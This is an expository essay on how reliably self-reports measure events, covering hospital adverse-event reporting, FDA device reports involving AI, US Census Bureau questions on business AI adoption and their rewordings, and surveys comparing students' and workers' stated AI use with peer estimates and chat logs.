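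At one hospital, a separate team also examined everything on file about the patients, including their earlier health records and financial data. Using this review as the standard, Classen and colleagues could calculate each method's sensitivity (the share of harmed patients it identified) and specificity (the share of unharmed patients it did not flag). They tested a broader set of codes, the Utah/Missouri classification, only at this hospital.

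| Method | Events found at three hospitals | Sensitivity at one hospital (%) | Specificity at one hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based chart review | 354 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8 | 98.5 |
| Utah/Missouri codes | – | 46.6 | 90.1 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 | 100 |

Voluntary reports accounted for 1 percent of the 393 events in the study and for none of the eight deaths, the most severe category. The result for automated screening depended heavily on the list of codes. The broader list identified nearly half of the harmed patients but also wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients.

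The article has two weaknesses. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, paid for part of the study, and all of the researchers had ties to the institute. The three methods' event counts also add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the tally did not show the overlaps. Capture–recapture would need those overlaps to estimate a total.

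*Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a less extreme estimate from a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4 percent of the events that trigger-based methods find. The estimates of 1, 4 and 14 percent differ partly because the studies counted different things as reports and as harm.

### How far to trust a chart

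A chart contains only what somebody wrote down. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read about it afterward. The same nurses and doctors write both the chart and the incident report, so an event none of them noticed is likely to be missing from both. These omissions make the capture rate look higher than it is.

Reviewers also disagree about what a chart shows. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

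**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 90 percent of charts but would have agreed on 71 percent by chance, kappa is about 0.65. The trigger tool's average kappa is also about 0.65 across the studies in a review that the Estonian article cites.

Other studies found lower agreement. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* found a kappa of 0.5 for whether a chart contained any warning sign. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team that reviewed the same charts a year later largely agreed with its earlier judgment on whether a drug had caused harm (0.74), but different reviewers agreed much less with each other (0.24). A review by one consistent team can therefore look more reliable than it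 is.

Neither problem changes the main result of the 2012 audit. If a fifth of the 293 events were not harm, and the hospitals had captured none of those, the capture rate would rise from 14 to 17 percent. If half were not harm, it would rise to 27 percent. If the charts instead showed only three quarters of the true harm, and the hospitals had captured none of the rest, the rate would fall to 10 percent.

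The hospitals may also have lost reports or withheld them out of concern about liability, and they no longer had the full report for 21 of the 40 captured events, so the true capture rate could be somewhat higher than the one measured. The rate also depends on how harm is defined. The physicians in the 2018 review considered only 43 percent of the events preventable, and a hospital that uses incident reports to prevent errors may not want the other 57 percent in its system.

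### Medical devices that use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). To find the reports that concern AI, analysts first have to identify which devices contain it. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, for example, matched the FDA's list of AI devices with MAUDE data. Such a match shows that the device contains AI, but not that the AI was involved in the reported event.

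The law firm Epstein Becker Green counted a mean of 230 reports per AI device, but the median was 4 and the most common number was 1. The half of these devices with the fewest reports therefore accounted for less than 1 percent of the total, which mostly reflects a few products. The firm's averages exclude devices with no reports, which may be safe, rarely used or faulty in ways that nobody has noticed.

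An increase in reports is hard to interpret, as the TruDi Navigation System shows. The system guides surgeons during sinus operations, and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined it in February 2026. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about the system in its first three years or so on the market. The manufacturer announced new AI features in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. If the later reports cover about four years, the yearly rate rose roughly ninefold.

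The AI may have made the device more dangerous. Surgeons may also have used it more often, or become more willing to report problems once they knew it contained AI. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of operations and a check of surgical records, as well as the reports.

StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, warns that reports often omit the date and location of the event. Without a date, an analyst cannot tell how long it took to report the event or reliably assign it to a year. The fields that StarFish Medical considers most relevant include the brand name, the type of event, the problem with the device and a written description. None of these is specifically about AI, so AI's role may appear only in the description, if the person who wrote it knew AI was involved.

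That person may have had no reason to suspect the AI. Suppose a program marks a scan as normal, the radiologist agrees, and a tumor becomes obvious a year later. Hospital staff already leave out events with no visible error and harms they regard as expected. This event would fit both descriptions, because nothing broke and every such program misses some tumors. The hospital might record it as a late diagnosis or not record it at all.

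Excessive errors are even harder to recognize if nobody measured the normal rate before the device went on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls were uncommon but came soon after clearance, and mainly affected products without clinical validation. In a sample of 903 devices, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) likewise found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. If missed errors are also more common for these devices, the recalls understate the difference between them and other devices.

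Ren and colleagues also estimated that incorrect use was associated with about three times the risk of recall, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no difference. An incident in this category can look like the user's mistake even when the AI's output was misleading. Chart review might not settle the question, because physicians could find the late diagnosis in the patient's record but could trace it to the program only if the hospital had also kept the program's output.

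## The US Census question on business use of AI

Official US figures on business use of AI depend on what someone at each firm tells the Census Bureau, because most firms keep no record of their AI use comparable to a patient's chart. A chart can contain evidence of harm that nobody reported. AI use is mostly a habit, so forgetting matters less than how the Bureau words the question and who answers it.

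### The survey

The Census Bureau added a question about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million private nonfarm businesses with employees. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. The AI question covers the previous two weeks, and the possible answers include "do not know".

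About 16 percent of businesses responded in the first winter. Two years later, around 10 percent did, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Each round still gets about 20,000 responses, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. With a simple random sample of that size, an 18 percent estimate would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Nonresponse could cause a much larger error. The Bureau weights the answers by state, sector and size, but if nonrespondents used AI at a rate five points below that of similar respondents, the estimate would still be 4.5 points too high. The actual size and direction of that difference are unknown.

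One response covers the whole company, however many offices or factories it has. The Bureau mostly contacts businesses using email addresses they gave in earlier Census surveys. It considered surveying each location separately, but companies told its interviewers they were unwilling to supply the addresses.

### The 2025 rewording

The Census Bureau originally asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Before the launch, the Bureau tested the question in cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understand a draft question and arrive at an answer. Most could answer it. The most common difficulty was deciding what qualifies as AI, so the Bureau added a link to a definition. Some interviewees worked in finance or accounting and knew little about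 their company's technical plans. The tests suggested that such respondents would choose "do not know".

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question was worded narrowly to capture substantial uses of AI, not tasks such as drafting emails. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could therefore correctly answer "no".

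On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the same bakery should now answer "yes". The measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent. Actual growth in AI use explains little of this increase. Allen reports that the old measure had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point. A longer AI supplement that began on the same day probably explains little of the increase either. It might have made respondents think harder about their answers, but the rate stayed at 17.5 percent or more after the supplement ended in February.

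The effect differed by industry. By Allen's figures, the new wording raised the rate from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing. Nearly everything a law firm does could count as producing a service, but a manufacturer's marketing department clearly does not produce goods.

The 10 percent figure may therefore have been accurate for the narrower question businesses were asked, but it misled people who read it as the share of businesses using AI for any purpose.

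### A prediction from Europe

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to estimate how much AI use the old question missed. The European Union's survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose, and what they use them for. On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

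In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms said they used AI in producing goods or services. Applying the European relationship to that figure predicts that 34 percent used AI for any purpose. By October the US production figure had reached 10 percent, which would predict 45.4 percent for any purpose, but the rate measured with the new question was 17 percent.

The two predictions imply an approximate formula:

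**use for any purpose ≈ 7 + 3.8 × use in production**

Both uses are in percent. The formula works well enough for the average EU country, where about 4 percent of firms use AI in production, but it does not seem to work for the United States. Only Austria and Sweden had production rates above 7 percent, so a rate of 10 percent is near or beyond the edge of the European data. The rewording also multiplied the US rate by only about 1.7 overall, and by 2.6 in manufacturing, the largest proportional increase among the five industries Allen compares.

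One likely reason is that US respondents read "producing goods or services" more broadly than European respondents read "production processes". In the supplement, 52 percent of US firms that used AI used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. Production was among the least common functions. Overall, 18 percent of firms used AI, so if no more than 41 percent of those used it in production, at most about 7 percent of all firms did. Yet 10 percent had answered "yes" to the old question shortly before. Some of those firms must have had other work in mind, and the European formula then counted that work again.

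Another possible explanation, from the St. Louis Fed, is that a list of eight technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question with a few examples does not. Specific prompts similarly led respondents to report more incidents in the crime survey. The Census Bureau's two AI supplements, which contained longer lists, also found higher rates. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but this makes little difference.

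The comparison is good evidence that a question about production misses many uses of AI. But it only weakly supports a true US rate of 34 or 45 percent in late 2025, because nobody has shown that American firms divide their AI use among business functions as European firms do.

### 18, 41 and 78 percent

Allen's note compares the Census survey with two others. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI for their job. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks executives which of seven types of technology their firm uses, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. This survey's results are employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. The table adds an employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

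| Estimate (late 2025) | Who answers | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | One contact per company | Firms that used AI in any business function |
| 32% | One contact per company | Employees of such firms |
| 41% | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
| 54% | Executives | Employees of firms that use large language models |
| 78% | Executives | Employees of firms that use any of seven technologies |

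Very different percentages for AI use can all be correct. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its employees use it. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, 91 percent of employees work for a firm that does, and 45.5 percent of employees use it themselves.

The actual US economy is nearly as lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce, and they are the most likely to use AI. Allen therefore concludes that differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the estimates vary so much.

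The Census Bureau's supplement, published a month after the note, suggests a smaller role for weighting. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78 percent. Another 24 points separate the executives' figure for large language models from their higher figure for all seven technologies. That difference is mainly due to definition, since a factory with robots but no chatbot counts only in the higher figure.

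The remaining gap of 22 points, from 32 to 54 percent, is harder to explain by differences in what the surveys measure. Large language models are only one kind of AI, so the executives' figure for them should be lower than the Census figure for AI in general, but it is much higher. The Census respondents may have missed some use, the executives may have exaggerated, or firms interested in AI may have been more willing to answer the Atlanta Fed's survey. The two-week reference period could also contribute.

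Comparing the figures for workers provides another test. According to the Census supplement, firms whose workers use AI in their tasks employ 41 percent of the workforce. In the survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers said they use generative AI. Both figures can be exactly right only if every employee of those firms uses it and no one else does. Counting only people who used it in the previous week lowers the individual figure to 35 percent, but about 86 percent of those firms' employees would still have to be weekly users.

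The two populations differ somewhat (the Census survey leaves out government, for example), but probably not enough to explain the conflict. Either firms underreport their workers' use or individuals overreport their own. Individuals sometimes hide or exaggerate their use, but the firms' answers seem more likely to be wrong, because the person answering for a large firm can observe only a small part of it.

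### Who answers for the firm

The person who completes the Census questionnaire answers for everyone else at the company and, like the proxies in the household studies, can report only the AI use they know about. AI use is easy to see in a two-person office but not in a company with 5,000 employees.

In late 2025, about 10 to 11 percent of respondents chose "do not know". The Bureau keeps these firms in the total, so they lower the reported rate of AI use as much as a "no" does. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 18 percent to about 20 percent. If all of them used AI, the true rate would be about 29 percent, and if none did, it would remain 18 percent. Allen is therefore probably right that these answers are not the main reason for the gap between surveys.

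Treating "do not know" answers as "no" can cause more error in an employment-weighted estimate of AI use than in a count of firms, because the firms that give these answers are larger on average. In the first AI supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that firms answering "do not know" about current use averaged 49 employees, compared with 34 for users and 19 for non-users. Firms unsure about both current and future use were 8 percent of all firms but employed almost 19 percent of workers.

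A confident but mistaken "no" is worse than a "don't know", because it looks the same in the data as a correct "no". Bonney and colleagues give the example of AI embedded in a supplier's software, which a firm may use without knowing it, a failure of detection in the reporting chain.

Other answers reflect a failure to recognize AI use, or at least a different idea of what it means for a business to use AI. In the second supplement, 23 percent of firms reported that workers used AI in their tasks, but only 18 percent reported using it in a business function. So at least 5 percent of all firms must have reported use by workers but not by the business. The true share is higher, because some firms reported the opposite combination. Each firm gave both answers on the same questionnaire, so ignorance of workers' AI use can't easily explain the difference. A respondent may know that an accountant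 checks letters with a chatbot but think that "this business" uses AI only if management has bought or approved it.

The reference period could explain part of the five points. The extra questions in the first supplement covered six months, while the main question covered two weeks. If the second supplement also used six months for worker use, it would also have counted firms whose staff had last used AI in the autumn.

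Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the proxy problem by surveying senior executives. According to Allen, they argue that executives are in the best position to describe a firm's use of AI. Their paper, *Firm Data on AI*, covers nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent of their firms actively used AI.

That is plausible for decisions made at the top. An executive is likely to know about a large software contract or a new customer chatbot, while the accountant who receives the Census email may not. It is less plausible for tools that employees adopt on their own. Researchers call a person who reports on a whole organization a key informant, and a senior informant isn't necessarily the best informed about every subject. A support manager, for example, may know much better than an executive which programs the staff use each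 day.

Executives may also generalize from their own habits. More than two thirds of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Since one user is enough, "yes" is an accurate answer for many of their firms, but it is little evidence of whether anyone else there uses AI. Executives also expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, whereas employees expected AI to increase it by 0.5 percent.

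Allen adds that social desirability bias may have changed direction. When chatbots were new, companies worried about security, so respondents might have preferred not to mention using them. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to present AI as a way to improve efficiency. If so, executives, who have a better view of the firm than lower-ranking respondents, also have a stronger motive to answer "yes".

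No one has compared the Census answers, executives' answers and software logs of the same firms. Without that comparison, the best reading of the executives' 78 percent is Allen's suggestion that it is an upper bound on the share of people who work where AI tools are available.

### Occasional users

The two-week reference period leaves little time for forgetting, but it excludes firms that use AI only now and then. Suppose that a firm uses AI at random times, on average λ times a day. The chance of at least one use in a period of T days is

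**1 − e^(−λT)**

A firm that uses AI once a month on average has λ = 1/30.4 per day. Its chance of using AI at least once in 14 days is 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37 percent. If every firm were like this, a perfectly accurate survey would find that 37 percent had used AI in the past two weeks, although all of them use it in most years.

Telescoping, or counting uses from before the reference period, raises the figure again. The next table also shows what would happen if respondents included uses from the preceding week, making the period effectively three weeks long.

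| Average use | Counted with correct dates (%) | Counted if respondents include an extra week (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Once a quarter | 14 | 21 |
| Once a month | 37 | 50 |
| Once a week | 86 | 95 |

Real use is less random than this. An accounting firm might use a chatbot every day in tax season and hardly at all in August, so its answer would depend on when it filled out the questionnaire.

The effect also shrinks quickly as the number of users grows. If five employees each use AI once a month, independently of one another, the firm has a 90 percent chance of at least one use in two weeks. Occasional use therefore matters mostly for very small firms, but about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. In larger firms that use AI, somebody has almost certainly used it within the two weeks, and the difficulty is that the respondent may not know.

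Surveys differ on how common occasional users are. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job and 35 percent had done so in the previous week, so a question covering only one week would miss about one user in seven. The share of occasional users is higher in the Census Bureau's household survey. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that, among workers who had used AI for at least one task on the survey's list, 24 percent had used it every day in the previous week and another 46 percent had used it on at least one day. The other 30 percent had apparently not used it that week.

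A measure of current AI use correctly leaves out a firm that last used a chatbot months earlier. Leaving out such firms is an error only if the aim is to count every firm that ever uses AI.

### Payments as a check

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an AI user when it pays for AI products or services, so its measure does not depend on what a respondent knows or wants to say. In January 2026, Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share of AI users at 46.6 percent and attributed the gap between its figure and the Census Bureau's to the Bureau's reliance on a survey question. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that Ramp's figure had passed 50 percent by September. The Census figure that month was about 24 percent.

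Ramp's criticism was partly right, because the old question excluded many uses of AI. But the reworded question covers any business function and still gives a figure less than half of Ramp's.

Part of the remaining gap must come from Ramp's customer base. Its index covers businesses that use its cards and software, and they may well be more interested in new technology than the average firm. A family restaurant that pays its bills by check is in the Census Bureau's population but probably not in Ramp's. The data therefore don't support the blog's phrase "all businesses". Reweighting by size or industry would help only if Ramp's customers resembled other businesses of the same size or in the same industry.

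Payment data also miss free chatbots, subscriptions that employees buy with their own money, and AI features included in the price of office software. They can still count a subscription that nobody has opened for months. The omissions make the index too low for Ramp's customers, but the customer base probably makes it too high for the country. The size of either error is unknown, so 46.6 percent is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the national rate.

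Matching Ramp's customers with their own Census answers would test the accuracy of those answers, which comparing the two totals cannot do because they describe different businesses. If a firm answered "no" but had paid for a chatbot subscription in the reference period, its answer would probably be wrong, though this would require checking that somebody had used the subscription. A "yes" from a firm that had made no payment would not show an error, since the firm could be using a free tool. The match could therefore reveal many false "no" answers but few false "yes" answers.

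### The second rewording

Under the November 2025 wording, the national rate rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent by the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results. The question then changed again, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged.

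From 19 October the Bureau therefore asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that the term had formerly been artificial intelligence. The new question, reproduced in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), also has different examples, including data analysis, customer service agents and generative tools for marketing, product design or coding. These are closer to everyday business tasks than "natural language processing", so they could prompt more people to answer "yes". The new name could have the opposite effect, because superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which a literal-minded respondent would deny using.

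The first reading under the new wording was 24.2 percent, down from 24.6, and the second was 25.0. Consecutive readings come from different panels, so the small fall is weak evidence of an effect. A better test compares each panel with its own result twelve weeks earlier. This twelve-week increase was 2.6, 3.2, 2.1 and 3.1 points in the last four rounds before the change, and 2.4 and 2.6 points in the first two rounds after it. The rewording therefore seems to have had little net effect on the share answering "yes", though the effects of the new name and the new examples could have cancelled out.

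IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of respondents now say they are unsure, up from 10–11 percent at the end of 2025, and that nobody has established a link between the increase and the new name. Giving the old wording to a random half of each panel would have tested for a link directly. About 25 percent answer "yes" and 14 percent are unsure, so the rate of AI use among respondents could be anywhere from 25 to 39 percent, even if every definite answer is right.

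## Students and workers: stated AI use compared with logs and peers

People who report only their own AI use don't have to guess what their colleagues do, but they may hide or exaggerate their use, or not notice how often they use AI. Researchers have tested for these errors by asking people about their peers, using survey methods that conceal each person's answer, and examining chatbot histories.

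### A 30-point gap at the University of Chicago

Earlier surveys' estimates of AI use differed by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, suspected social desirability bias and surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates. They asked students about both their own AI use and that of other students, a method called indirect questioning. A student who is ashamed of using AI may deny it, but has no reason to deny that other students use it.

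About 60 percent of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. Imas said in the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that when students were asked how many days a week they used AI, their most common answer was zero to one, while their median answer for their peers was four to five.

The researchers then asked a separate group of 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, some said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the coursework alone. Another thought students feared expulsion. Imas concluded that the true figure was much closer to 90 percent than to 60, though he acknowledged that nobody had records of what the students did.

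The follow-up is good evidence that students associate AI use with shame, but weaker evidence of how many hid it from an anonymous survey. The second group was explaining other people's motives and had no special way of knowing whether those people had lied. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* therefore overstates the result when it says the follow-up confirms that social desirability bias explains the gap.

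### Hidden use or exaggerated peers

Let p be the true share of students who use AI, h the share of users who deny it, and e the amount by which students overestimate their peers. If nobody falsely claims to use AI, then

**stated own use = p(1 − h)**

**estimate for peers = p + e**

The survey supplies two numbers, but there are three unknowns. All of the following combinations would produce 60 and 90 percent.

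| True share of users | Users who deny it | Peer estimate too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30 points |
| 75% | 20% | 15 points |
| 90% | 33% | 0 points |

The researchers mention an alternative explanation, which is that students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. Students hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, so they can think everyone uses it when only a minority does. The Hechinger Report compares this to research showing that students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

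*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly said they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens. Eight felt comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. Students who hide their use from classmates might still report it truthfully in an anonymous survey. But if many students hide their use, peer estimates become less reliable, because classmates have to guess from the users they happen to see.

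The wording of the Chicago question could explain part of the gap without any lying or misperception. The Hechinger Report describes the 90 percent as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas describes asking about "a representative friend". If 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student is a user, so every respondent could correctly answer "yes". Asking what percentage of students use AI would avoid this problem.

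Students at a liberal arts college answered a question of that kind for *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). Their average guess was that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, while 62.0 percent said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The 2.5-point gap is probably too small, because the question about their own use included occasional and nonacademic use. Still, the result is a reason not to add 30 points to the rate of use reported in every student survey. Groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates for their peers, which suggests that students judge partly by the people around them.

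Chat histories from the same students could separate the two errors. The share of users who had answered "no" would give h, and the difference between the average peer estimate and the true share of users would give e. An easier test would be to give a random half of the students a more private way to answer. If fear of exposure explains the gap, more students in that half should report using AI, but their estimates for peers should stay the same.

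The Chicago survey took place in the winter of 2024–25, and shame may have faded since then, as Imas expected. *Research paper: Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026*, a blog post, describes a survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher in which 84 percent of students at one university reported using generative AI at least weekly, so at most 16 percent of respondents could be hiding weekly use. The higher figure could reflect more use, less hiding, or a different student body.

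### Questions that conceal the answer

A **list experiment** estimates how common a sensitive behaviour is without revealing who does it. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 employees to find out how many have used a chatbot against its rules. A random half receive three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and report only how many are true. The other half receive the same three plus "I have used a chatbot against company rules". If the first group's average is 1.40 and the second group's is 1.65, the difference of 0.25 means that about 25 percent have broken the rule.

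In **randomized response**, chance hides the answer. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" regardless if it lands tails. Out of 1,000 employees, about 500 will say "yes" because of the coin. If 625 say "yes" in all, the other 125 come from the 500 who answered truthfully, so the estimate is again 25 percent. In general,

**true share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1**

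Both methods reduce precision, because the coin and the harmless statements add variation that does not come from chatbot use. The table's list figures assume that the count of harmless statements has a standard deviation of 0.8 and is unrelated to chatbot use.

| Method | Result from 1,000 people | Estimate | Standard error | People needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 250 say "yes" | 25% | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
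| Randomized response | 625 say "yes" | 25% | 3.1 points | 5,000 |
| List experiment | Averages of 1.40 and 1.65 | 25% | 5.4 points | About 16,000 |

People also have to follow the instructions. If a tenth of those whose coin lands tails refuse to say "yes" because it looks like a confession, the number of "yes" answers falls from 625 to 575 and the estimate drops from 25 to 15 percent. Such distrust is common. Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 23 percent of respondents trusted randomized response to keep them completely anonymous, although more than 79 percent said they fully understood the instructions. Neither method helps when people don't want to admit something to themselves.

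A higher estimate may not be more accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments against individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18 percent of the firms that the list method identified as evaders were honest, compared with 5 percent of those identified by the direct question, apparently because the list task confused respondents.

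*Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, describes work from Japan in which indirect questioning put the rate of cheating with ChatGPT at nearly three times what students admitted directly. Some of that difference could be due to confusion, but students plausibly hide more when asked about cheating than when asked about AI use in general. The newsletter also cites an Australian study in which two and a half times as many students admitted to submitting ghost-written assignments when they had an incentive to be truthful.

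*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that students are not shy about admitting AI plagiarism. In its anonymous survey, about a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted to it. The study has no true rate to compare this with, so those students could be nearly all of the plagiarists or a minority of them. Only one of the 15 students offered an interview accepted.

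### Paid survey participants

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed paid study participants on Prolific, an online platform, using both a direct question and a list experiment. They asked 504 people directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Another 1,996 took part in a double list experiment, in which everyone receives two lists and only one includes the sensitive statement. Each person therefore serves as a comparison for others on one list, which makes the estimate more precise.

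The direct question gave an estimate of 11.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8.7 to 14.3), and the list experiment gave 14.2 percent (9.7 to 18.7). The list experiment's interval is wider even though it had four times as many participants. Judging by these intervals, it would have needed about ten times as many participants as the direct question to be equally precise.

The three-point difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is roughly five points either way. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no users hiding their AI use to more than a third doing so.

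The same researchers then examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the histories with records of 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had answered or materially contributed to part of the study, based on the exchanges during each submission. By this measure, 68.4 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but this affected only 1 percent of submissions.

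About 63 percent of the people in the survey sample also used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the workers who donated histories, at least 43 percent of the whole sample would have used AI on a study, nearly four times the share that said so. Fear of exposure does not easily explain the gap, since even the top of the list experiment's interval is below 19 percent. Forgetting is a better explanation, because the question covered a person's whole time on the platform and 40 percent of the affected submissions contained only one ChatGPT exchange.

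The 68.4 percent may be too high, because a single mistake by the language model is enough to count a worker as a user. Workers with any overlap between ChatGPT use and submissions had an average of 39 overlapping submissions. If the model wrongly flagged only 2 percent of these, a worker with 39 overlaps and no real assistance would still have a 55 percent chance of being counted as a user. The model agreed fairly well with a human annotator on 100 submissions (a kappa of 0.76), but not well enough to rule out such an overcount. The 1 percent figure for submissions is much less sensitive to these mistakes. The logs also lead to undercounting, because they don't cover other chatbots, which three quarters of the donors used regularly.

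### Chat histories and self-image

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared answers and logs from the same people. They divided the use of chatbots for subjective personal questions into eight roles. In four, the user asks the chatbot for an interpretation, a judgment, a decision or a personal message. In the other four, the user asks for help with one of these, such as possible approaches instead of a decision, or edits to a message the user has drafted.

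The participants were 52 Americans recruited through Prolific who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. They first said which roles they used and ranked them by frequency, then uploaded their chat histories to a tool in which a language model labelled each message. The histories contained 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent role. When asking the chatbot to decide or judge was among a person's top three roles in the logs, the person omitted it from the self-report or ranked it in the bottom three 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for requests for help with thinking. The result was the same when Cheng and colleagues used only logs from the six months the question covered.

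Careless answers alone would not produce this difference, because they would leave out both kinds of use equally often. People also overreported the more flattering kind. When they placed a request for help among their top three, it ranked in their bottom three in the logs 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for requests to decide or judge. This second comparison is weaker evidence of bias. Some kinds of requests for help were rare in the logs, so even people who picked roles at random would often have overrated them.

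Asking the chatbot to list considerations without giving a verdict ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs. Asking it to decide ranked third in the self-reports and first in the logs.

Some participants may have understood the roles differently than the language model did, although 92 percent agreed that the resulting report described their use accurately. Two thirds expressed surprise in their comments, which suggests that most had not lied. They may never have noticed the pattern, or may have preferred to think that they made their own decisions. Hiding their answers from the researchers would not have corrected either error.

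The sample is small and unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. People willing to upload years of personal conversations may also have less to hide than others. The rankings don't show whether people underestimate their total AI use.

### What employees say and what software records

Research on phones and social media found similar errors before chatbots became common. *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, an article by Indeemo, a company that offers screen-recording research, summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues. The meta-analysis combined 106 comparisons between people's reports of their digital media use and logs of the same use. The reports correlated only moderately with the logs and were rarely accurate.

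A correlation shows whether heavy users report more than light users, not whether the amounts are right. If everyone reported half of their true use, the correlation would be perfect but the total would be 50 percent too low. Indeemo also describes an earlier study by Scharkow in which different characteristics predicted underreporting and overreporting, so no single correction factor would fix both.

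Indeemo's study followed seven people through six days of screen recordings. All seven used more than one AI assistant, and all had described some part of their week wrongly. One had named ChatGPT as his tool, but corrected himself and said he used Copilot for everything. Seven volunteers can't show how common such mistakes are, but a survey that asks about a named product could go wrong in this way.

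There is less evidence about employees. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of people who use Microsoft's Copilot assistant at work, reports that users often felt they were not using it enough. It suggests comparing stated and logged use in future research.

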